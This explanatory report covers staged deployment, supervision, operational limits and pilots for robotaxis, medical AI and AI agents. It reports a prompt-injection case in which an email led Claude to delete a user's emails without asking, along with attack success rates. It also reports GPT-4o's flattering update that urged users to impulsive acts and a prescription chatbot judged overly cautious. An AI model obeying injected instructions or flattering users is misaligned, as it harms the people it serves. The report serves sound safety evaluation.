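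Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic has since made the default reviewer for many customers, blocked 89% of the same commands.

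The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. Using both the testers and the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, and about 110 would still have got through.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real customer, and Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product. But real users also avoid the checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users weren't assigned to these groups at random, so other differences between the groups might explain part of the gap.

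If one classifier replaces many human reviewers, a blind spot in it could affect every customer at once, whereas a careless user endangers one project.

People may supervise better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, because they may reject plans as a matter of taste. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a similar pattern among experienced users, who approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more often when something looks wrong.

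### Which failures supervision reveals, hides and causes

Supervision is good at revealing frequent faults in familiar conditions, because supervisors see these faults often enough to stay alert. It can also reveal faults in unfamiliar conditions if the supervisor notices in time and someone later works out what the system would have done.

Rare faults are more likely to stay hidden with a human supervisor. If the supervisor handles a fault well, the log shows only a takeover, and a supervisor who has seen no errors for months may miss the fault. Supervision can also hide the effects of faults shared by many cars. If a software error stops two hundred test cars at the same moment, their safety drivers can drive them away, and the developer never sees the streets the cars would have blocked. Passengers may also misuse the system less often with an employee in the car.

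Supervision creates faults of its own, including late takeovers, crashes by remote drivers and approvals given out of habit. These need separate records because they affect what a crash can show about the software. The Houston crash, for example, is weak evidence about how well Tesla's software drives, though it shows that the software couldn't leave a dead-end road by itself.

A developer can measure how well supervisors work by planting known errors, as the researchers did with the doctors and the coding testers. With a car, the developer can do this in a simulator or on a closed track, because planting an error on a public road would be dangerous. The error should come late in a long, uneventful shift, when the supervisor is most likely to miss it.

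## Restricting where the system may operate

Human supervisors miss errors, especially late in a quiet shift. A developer can also protect people by keeping the system out of situations it handles badly, which doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. For example, a robotaxi company can keep its cars off freeways, a medical software maker can accept images from only one model of camera, and an AI laboratory can block an agent from banking websites.

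These limits protect only against dangers that someone has foreseen and that the system or its operator can recognise in time. Waymo's recalls since late 2025 include failures to foresee a danger and failures to recognise one in time.

### How an operational design domain works

An operational design domain can specify places, weather, times of day, and types of road or traffic that must be present or absent, according to the definition NHTSA gave Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025). A simple domain might be mapped streets in central Phoenix with speed limits up to 45 miles an hour, day or night, except in heavy rain.

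Waymo describes its cars as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. The NTSB explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 system must do all the driving within its domain and stop safely by itself if something fails. When the company includes a road in that domain, it implies that the car can handle whatever happens there.

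Several mechanisms keep a car inside its domain. The regulator writes limits into the permit. The company marks roads as closed to its cars on the map they use to plan routes, and it can suspend service in bad weather. The car itself should stop safely if it detects conditions outside its domain. California's 2026 rules also let emergency officials electronically order a company to get its cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

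Limits on place and time are fairly easy to enforce because a car can nearly always determine its location and the time. A rule against driving through roadworks is much harder to enforce if the car doesn't recognise roadworks. The company then has to exclude something easier to identify, which is usually much larger than the hazard. Waymo, for example, has had to stop driving on whole freeways because of a problem with closed lanes.

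### Intended use and blocked websites

The nearest equivalent in medicine is a device's intended use, which specifies its purpose, the patients it suits and the equipment it needs. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it limited the software to detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with it. The images had to come from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. Software can check some of these limits, such as image quality, but it relies on the clinic for the patient's history. Doctors in the United States may also generally use an authorised device for other purposes if they judge it right for a patient.

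A research study has narrower limits because the ethics board approves specific hospitals and a written plan. These limits mostly end when the device goes on sale.

A developer can limit the tools an AI agent may use and the websites it may visit. An allowlist permits only the sites it names, much as a robotaxi may drive only within its mapped area. A blocklist permits every site except those it names. When Anthropic began piloting a browser agent in August 2025, it used a blocklist that covered categories such as financial services and pirated content. A blocklist lets the agent do more, but it doesn't stop the agent from visiting a dangerous site that is missing from the list. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its hacking tests, where it named some systems as off limits but left the rest of the internet open.

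Even an allowlist controls only where the agent goes, not what it encounters there. A customer review on an approved shopping site, for example, may contain hidden instructions for the agent.

Topics are harder to restrict than websites. A developer can tell a chatbot to discuss only cooking, but users can still type anything, and the model has to judge whether a question about poisonous mushrooms counts as cooking. If it judges badly, the limit fails, just as a ban on driving through roadworks fails if the car can't recognise them.

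### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. It later added Miami and Austin. Within a year it had recalled its cars twice for entering closed parts of freeways. A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect, with a plan to fix it. Waymo owns all the affected cars and can update their software itself, without bringing them to a garage.

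*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July, describes the first recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports on the documents for the second.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Public freeway rides begin |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
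| 18 May | In the Bay Area, seven cars drive between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight times |
| 9 November | Cars enter closed lanes three more times |
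| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo says it has paused freeway rides in every state |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, with no permanent repair yet |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events. But a car travelling at speed through roadworks endangers workers who believe the lane is closed.

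In the first group of entries, in Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs closing the ramps to planned roadworks. Waymo responded with operational changes, including better awareness of closures. In the second group, in the Bay Area, the cars drove between cones, either because they didn't recognise the construction zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. Waymo's changes after April had not prevented the second group.

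The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Four months later, cars were again entering closed lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo attributed the new entries to "unusual circumstances". That explanation doesn't establish whether the June repair failed on closures it was designed for or the cars had met a kind it didn't cover. The California DMV saw a recurring problem, and its spokesman pointed out in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

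The DMV's decision also cited an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris ahead. The June software had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when the cars detected a possible construction zone. That improvement may not have helped here, because a traffic break can happen far from any roadworks.

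The DMV wants Waymo to show that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Until then, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. This step back is sensible because the company can keep learning about closures while someone is there to steer away from them.

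### Why a repair needs its own exposure

To find out whether a repair works, the developer needs new exposure to the particular hazard, in this case freeway closures. Ordinary freeway miles provide very little evidence.

Suppose a fleet meets ten different closures a week. In the roughly 14 weeks between Waymo's return to freeways in June and the start of October, it would meet 140. If no car entered a closed lane, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about one entry per 47 closures. This is a weak result, even though the cars might have driven millions of freeway miles in that time.

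A partly successful repair can look like a complete one. If the repair had only halved the rate at which the cars entered closures, from one in 50 to one in 100, they would still have about a 25% chance of getting through 140 closures without entering any. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures with no entries. These figures are invented, because Waymo's June filing doesn't give the number of closures its cars encountered before or after the repair.

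Waymo's filings list 24 entries in all. If the three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November are among the eight from the autumn, 18 of the 24 happened on just four days. Several cars probably met the same closure and made the same mistake, so a tester should count each closure once, however many cars entered it.

A company can collect this evidence faster by seeking out road closures. Road agencies publish many planned closures, so the company can send supervised cars to a different one every night. It can also replay recordings of the earlier entries through the new software, though the next closure may be laid out differently.

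### Faults within the permitted conditions

Waymo also recalled its cars for three faults that appeared on roads where it already allowed them to drive. Such a fault may appear because the cars met a new condition, entered a new city, or became numerous enough to encounter something rare. The cause affects what the developer should do next, but it isn't always clear from the filings.

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), Waymo explained that some of its cars had stopped for a bus and then driven on too early. The software already included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, it began to classify the car it was driving as blocking a school bus and needing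 to move.

Waymo's account therefore points to a software update rather than any of the three usual explanations. The cars were still within their domain, but the update had made them less safe there. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo finished installing a repair on 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, in December.

Operating in a new city may still have helped expose the fault. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo had launched in both cities that year. But the Austin bus in the NTSB's case carried cameras to record passing vehicles, so the fault may just have been easier to notice there.

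The violations continued after the repair. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened afterwards. The rate may still have fallen, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, and NHTSA could count incidents for much longer after that. For example, if there were ten incidents a month for two months, then three a month for nine school months, 27 of the 47 would come after the repair, despite a 70% drop in the rate.

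NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, the figure needed to calculate a rate. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked the assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant incorrectly answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five human drivers. An investigator who counted only violations would wrongly blame this one on the repaired software.

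School buses run at predictable times, so Waymo could have kept its cars away from them until it had more evidence. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, and that Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. The later incidents suggest that a temporary limit on hours would have been wiser.

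On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mile-an-hour limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used its maps and weather controls to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a permanent repair in May.

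The cars had encountered a condition they couldn't handle, but the filing doesn't explain why the fault came to light when it did. It doesn't give the location, so readers can't tell whether Waymo had recently expanded there. A larger fleet would also be more likely to encounter a flood. The recall covers systems going back to March 2022, which suggests the fault could have gone unnoticed for years because the right kind of rain hadn't fallen.

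Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's hand signals, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view. The recall again covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

The cars had encountered hand signals before, and an unusual sequence of events caused the trouble. A growing fleet will encounter more such sequences. The collision could have happened in a new location, though, because Waymo's public statement named neither the city nor the date. Officers also direct traffic by hand when traffic lights fail, as they did during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, so many cars could have the same problem on one evening.

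A developer can't define the domain in advance to exclude every difficult situation. Hogan lists further cases that a car might meet at a junction, such as someone other than a police officer directing traffic, and expects companies to solve them as they come up. Hogan may well be right, but other people on the road bear some of the risk while the company learns.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

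Medical software can also be poorly suited to the places where people most need it. In 2018 and 2019, Google researchers observed the company's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy in use at 11 clinics in Thailand. Emma Beede and colleagues described the results in 2020 in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 images through the system, and it rejected 21% as too poor to assess. Many of the clinics couldn't darken the room enough to take a good photograph. Patients with rejected images were told to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean taking more time off work. Slow internet connections also delayed the results.

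The rejections were partly a safety feature, since the system could have missed disease by guessing from a blurred photograph. But a limit that excludes a fifth of the images also makes the system much less useful. An accuracy figure that covers only the accepted images wouldn't reflect this, so a clinic should also ask for the rejection rate.

Later evidence on accuracy was much better. A 2022 study by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening retinopathy cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists who reviewed the images, and had about the same rate of false alarms. So the system could work well in Thailand, but the earlier study had found practical obstacles that accuracy tests would have missed.

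### Why a good record may not carry over

A system's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in different conditions, weighted by how often it operates in each. Suppose 1% of a company's miles are on freeways, and its cars fail ten times as often there as on city streets. The overall rate is then only 9% higher than the city rate, so the freeway problem is easy to miss. If the company then opens freeways to everyone and they make up 30% of its miles, the overall rate will be 3.7 times the city rate, even though the cars are no worse than before.

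Waymo's strong record of avoiding injuries comes mostly from city streets, and its published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The record is still useful evidence about skills the cars need everywhere, such as keeping a safe distance. It is much weaker evidence about how they handle closed ramps or traffic breaks, which they seldom encounter in a city.

Minimum mileage rules don't ensure that a car is tested in every condition it may meet. California requires 50,000 miles at each testing phase for light vehicles, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If a car drove that distance without a failure, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about one in 17,000 miles, but only for the mix of roads in the test, and it could easily drive that far without meeting a flood.

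### Widening one condition at a time

Before extending the domain, a developer should list what will change and ask which parts of the existing record still apply. For a new city, the list might include road markings, weather, school bus rules and how police direct traffic. For medical software, it might include the camera, the lighting, the patients and the internet connection. Where little of the record applies, the developer should go back to an earlier stage for that condition alone. For example, a robotaxi company can bring back safety drivers on freeways while its cars continue to operate without them in the city.

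A developer can find the cause of a new failure more easily if it changes only one thing at a time. If a company adds freeways, night driving and a second city in the same month, and failures rise, it won't know which to withdraw. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in three regions at once, after its own testing. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the company's usual process as closed-course trials followed by phased tests on public roads. But if Waymo had started with Phoenix alone, it could have dealt with the ramp closures there before taking passengers on freeways elsewhere.

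A software release also changes the system, as the school bus fault showed. The developer should avoid widening the domain in the same weeks as a major release, and should check that each release still handles the hazards the old version handled well.

Changing one condition at a time can miss faults that appear only when two conditions combine. A car may cope with rain and roadworks separately but fail to see wet cones. Five conditions make ten pairs, and testing every pair on public roads would take a long time. In simulators and on closed tracks, engineers can choose the combinations most likely to cause harm and test those first.

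## Pilot programmes with real users

A system can stay within its permitted conditions, under good supervision, and still help no one. A pilot tests for this by putting the system into ordinary work with a limited number of sites or people and measuring what changes. Unlike in a silent trial, people act on the output, so researchers can find out whether doctors make better decisions and whether patients do better as a result.

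### Designing a pilot

Without a comparison group, a pilot can't separate the system's effect from everything else that changed at the same time. If a clinic's patients recover faster after it adopts an AI system, the cause might be the system, a new manager or the end of the flu season. Randomly assigning people to the system or the usual service gives the fairest comparison. In medicine, researchers often assign clinicians instead of patients, because a doctor who learns something from the system will apply that knowledge to every patient.

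Assigning clinicians makes the sample worth less than it looks, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by the "design effect":

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. With 94 patients per clinician and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is about 1.9, so 10,000 patients provide about as much evidence as 5,000 patients assigned individually.

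The outcomes people care about most, such as deaths and missed cancers, are often rare or slow to appear, so researchers tend to measure decisions as well, such as whether the doctor chose the right drug. Better decisions should lead to better health, but a pilot that measures only decisions doesn't show that they do. A pilot also has to last long enough for the chosen outcome to appear.

Before the pilot starts, the team should write down what would count as success, what would end the pilot early, and who can end it. A team that keeps checking its results and stops when they look good is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. Suppose it checks five times, after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level. A system with no effect would produce such a difference about 14% of the time.

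### Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. In February 2024 Penda gave its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which sent their notes to a language model for comment when they clicked a button. Penda reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored advice that was correct.

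*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda redesigned its decision support tool. The second version checks the notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read and acknowledge a red signal before they can continue.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right, because its early designs had problems that a test of the model's medical knowledge would have missed. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging a red warning triggered a new check before the clinician had finished typing, which could set off a string of pointless warnings.

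The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to about half of the 106 clinicians, and independent doctors looked for errors in the visit records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. Those figures imply that, by the reviewers' standard, clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in more than half of their visits, and a clinic that makes fewer errors has less to gain from the tool.

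The benefit grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Clinicians also seemed to learn from it, since the share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues think this encouragement is as necessary as a capable model and a well-designed tool. The results measure the software and the coaching together, so a clinic that only installs the software can't assume it will get the same benefit.

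In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study's authors work for Penda, OpenAI (whose model the tool uses) and Nairobi County, so independent evidence is valuable.

A randomised trial has since tested the same tool. Agweyu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it, according to ReachMD, a medical education service. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes the tool as safe and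 reports that it improved decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

The trial was too small to settle whether patients benefit or to rule out a small increase in harm. Each group had roughly 100 treatment failures, and chance alone would often produce a gap of ten or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need about 146,000 patients, before allowing for the design effect. The medical reference service epocrates also reported that detecting modest gains in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

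### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial had a much larger sample and a longer follow-up. It ran within the national breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. For half of the women, software marked suspicious areas and scored the images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

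In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) define interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one.

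The final results cover 105,915 women. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This 12% difference, which AusDoc credited to the software in its headline, is well within what chance would produce. In groups of about 53,000, the rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 cancers, a gap of 11.

The trial did establish non-inferiority, meaning that screening with the software was not worse than the old method by more than a margin set in advance. A screening programme short of radiologists can reasonably adopt a method that is about as safe and takes 44% less reading. AusDoc also reported 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, but that figure is based on even smaller numbers.

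This trial provides stronger evidence than most pilots because it used random assignment and measured an outcome that appears after the scan. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded it. Its results don't support using the software alone, though, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using a chatbot there to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to handle controlled drugs, change a dose or start a new treatment.

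The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review. In October, Utah authorised Nolla Health to run a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. That pilot has firmer rules for advancing, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes.

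| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review every case beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, two doctors each |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% a month | 10% a month |
| Pass mark for the next phase | Measures named, but no pass marks | Targets including 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events |

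*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The contract requires only 250 patients in total. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes the rule the same way.

If doctors found no errors in 250 cases, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1.2%, or one in 83. That limit would hold for every drug class if each had 250 cases, but if there were only 250 cases overall, the limit for a single class would usually be much weaker. The approved list has about 190 drugs, including the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. If ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners, finding no errors among them would show only that the error rate for those drugs was below about one in four.

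The doctors sometimes disagreed with the chatbot. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. Doctors considered the chatbot overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

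The 97% is a generous measure. If two doctors each independently approved 80% of cases, 96% of cases would have at least one approval. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the chatbot gathered, so they might not notice a question it had failed to ask. The state has started an independent review. It should also define agreement before setting a pass mark, because in this example 80% would fail Nolla's 95% rule and 96% would pass.

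Nolla's rule is weaker than it sounds, because if doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 89%.

The Utah pilot has moved slowly and met resistance. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it, complaining that they had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). In July, ABC News reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase.

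The state meanwhile approved more pilots. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, listed four companies by October.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but it had no robust evidence of benefit either. Keeping a doctor in charge of every renewal protects patients well, but it means the pilot hasn't yet tested what happens without one. A comparison with patients who renew in the usual way would also help. According to Doctronic's proposal, doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so ordinary care has errors of its own.

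The second phase will be the first real test, and its design is unclear. The contract requires doctors to review every case for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reported that the company will sample 10%. If the chatbot makes a serious error for one patient in 200, a full review would probably find about five errors, while a 10% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one.

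### Anthropic's browser agent

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 paying customers a browser extension that let Claude click, type and fill in forms for them. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* warned that the agent might obey instructions hidden in a web page or email, an attack called prompt injection.

Anthropic had already tested the product against attacks, using 123 test cases in 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, before the new safeguards, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The software developer Simon Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". The risk to pilot users was probably lower, because they had to confirm high-risk actions by default, while the tests used a mode in which Claude acts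 on its own.

Ordinary use by 1,000 people could not have produced these figures. The chance of harm from a page is the chance that it contains an attack multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. Deliberate tests measure how often attacks succeed, while a pilot gives some idea of how many pages contain them. Suppose each user's agent reads 50 pages a day and one page in a million contains an attack. Together, the agents would encounter one attack every 20 days, and at an 11.2% success rate an attack would succeed about once every six months. A pilot in which no attack succeeded would therefore be no evidence that the agent resists attacks. Attackers also have little reason to target a product with 1,000 users, so the share of pages containing attacks would probably rise after release.

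A pilot is much better for finding ordinary faults, such as websites the agent can't operate or safeguards that block harmless actions. It can also supply examples for later tests. Anthropic now trains its models on a library of attacks collected partly by monitoring real use.

The extension has since become available to all paying customers. Anthropic reported in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that no attack in its original test succeeded against three of its newer models, even without extra safeguards, so it retired the test. Its current test uses stronger attacks from professional testers.

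| Model | Attacks that succeeded without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (the best available in November 2025) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% (current) |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.3% (current) |

The successful attacks on Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios. These are large improvements, but the first row shows that good results on old tests may not hold against new attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported significant progress against an automated attacker that combined known techniques, but the safeguards of that time barely helped against the newer attacks. The rule of three also can't be used to turn a score of 0% into a limit on future risk, because attackers don't choose their methods at random and can keep trying until something works.

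General release also changed the default so that a classifier, rather than the user, approves the agent's actions. Evidence from users who confirmed risky actions themselves may no longer apply.

### Why pilots flatter a system

The places that volunteer for a pilot are often the ones where it is most likely to go well. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and earlier automatic reminders had helped raise its compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. OpenAI calls Penda's focus on quality "uniquely strong". One of Doctronic's founders said the company chose Utah partly because the state was friendly to technology. Anthropic asked for trusted testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. This was a sensible precaution, but it left out the users whom a failure could harm most.

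A developer can reduce this bias by listing the sites that would eventually use the system and choosing among them at random. If only volunteers will take part, the developer can at least include some weaker sites, such as a clinic with slow internet or few senior staff, and record which sites declined and why. If every site will eventually get the system, the developer can randomise the order in which they receive it and use the sites still waiting as the comparison group.

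Pilot sites also tend to get more training than later customers will. The developer could give half of the sites only the standard training and compare the results. Penda's experience suggests the gap could be large, although the first version of its system also had a less convenient design.

Close support hides faults in a similar way. If an engineer fixes a failed connection within the hour, the site's results barely suffer, but a later customer might wait a week. The developer's staff should log every time they step in, and analysts should count each one as a failure that an ordinary user would have had. The results are more realistic if the developer withdraws the extra support for the last few weeks and keeps measuring.

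A short pilot can overstate or understate how well a system will work in longer use. Users may check the output carefully while the system is new and then stop, as Anthropic's coding testers did within a single session. But the benefit at Penda grew over time, so a pilot that ended early would have understated it. Reporting results by month shows whether they are improving or getting worse. Some effects, such as doctors losing skills they no longer practise, take longer to appear than almost any pilot lasts.

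The absence of attackers is the easiest bias to correct, because a developer can hire people to attack the system. Outside testers found possible weaknesses in Doctronic's system under adversarial use, while the state judged the risk to typical users low. The results of such attacks should be recorded separately from those of ordinary use, since combining them would overstate the risk in ordinary use and understate the risk under attack. The testers should know as much about the system as an attacker could learn after release and have time to adapt when their first attempts fail.

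## Limited previews of frontier models

Attackers rarely bother with a small pilot, so its results can look too good. But when a model is skilled at breaking into computers, the release may be small in order to keep attackers away from the model for a while.

A developer may release a limited preview to learn how the model fails before millions of people use it, or to give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model. To learn about failures, the developer needs users who resemble the eventual public, including some who will try to misuse the model. Trustworthy organisations with important software to protect are the right users for giving defenders a head start, but their experience won't show much about how a lonely teenager or a fraudster would use the model.

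### GPT-2's staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published only a small version, with 124 million weights. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

Between releases, OpenAI let outside researchers study the larger versions, and by November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. Releasing the full model therefore seemed unlikely to add much risk.

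OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and said this wasn't accurate enough to use alone. If one post in a hundred were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would raise about five false alarms for every correct one.

The nine-month delay gave OpenAI only limited control over the model. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI also couldn't reverse any step of its own release, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can at least withdraw it.

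### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A small user test can miss even a common failure if the developer measures the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it excessively flattering. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

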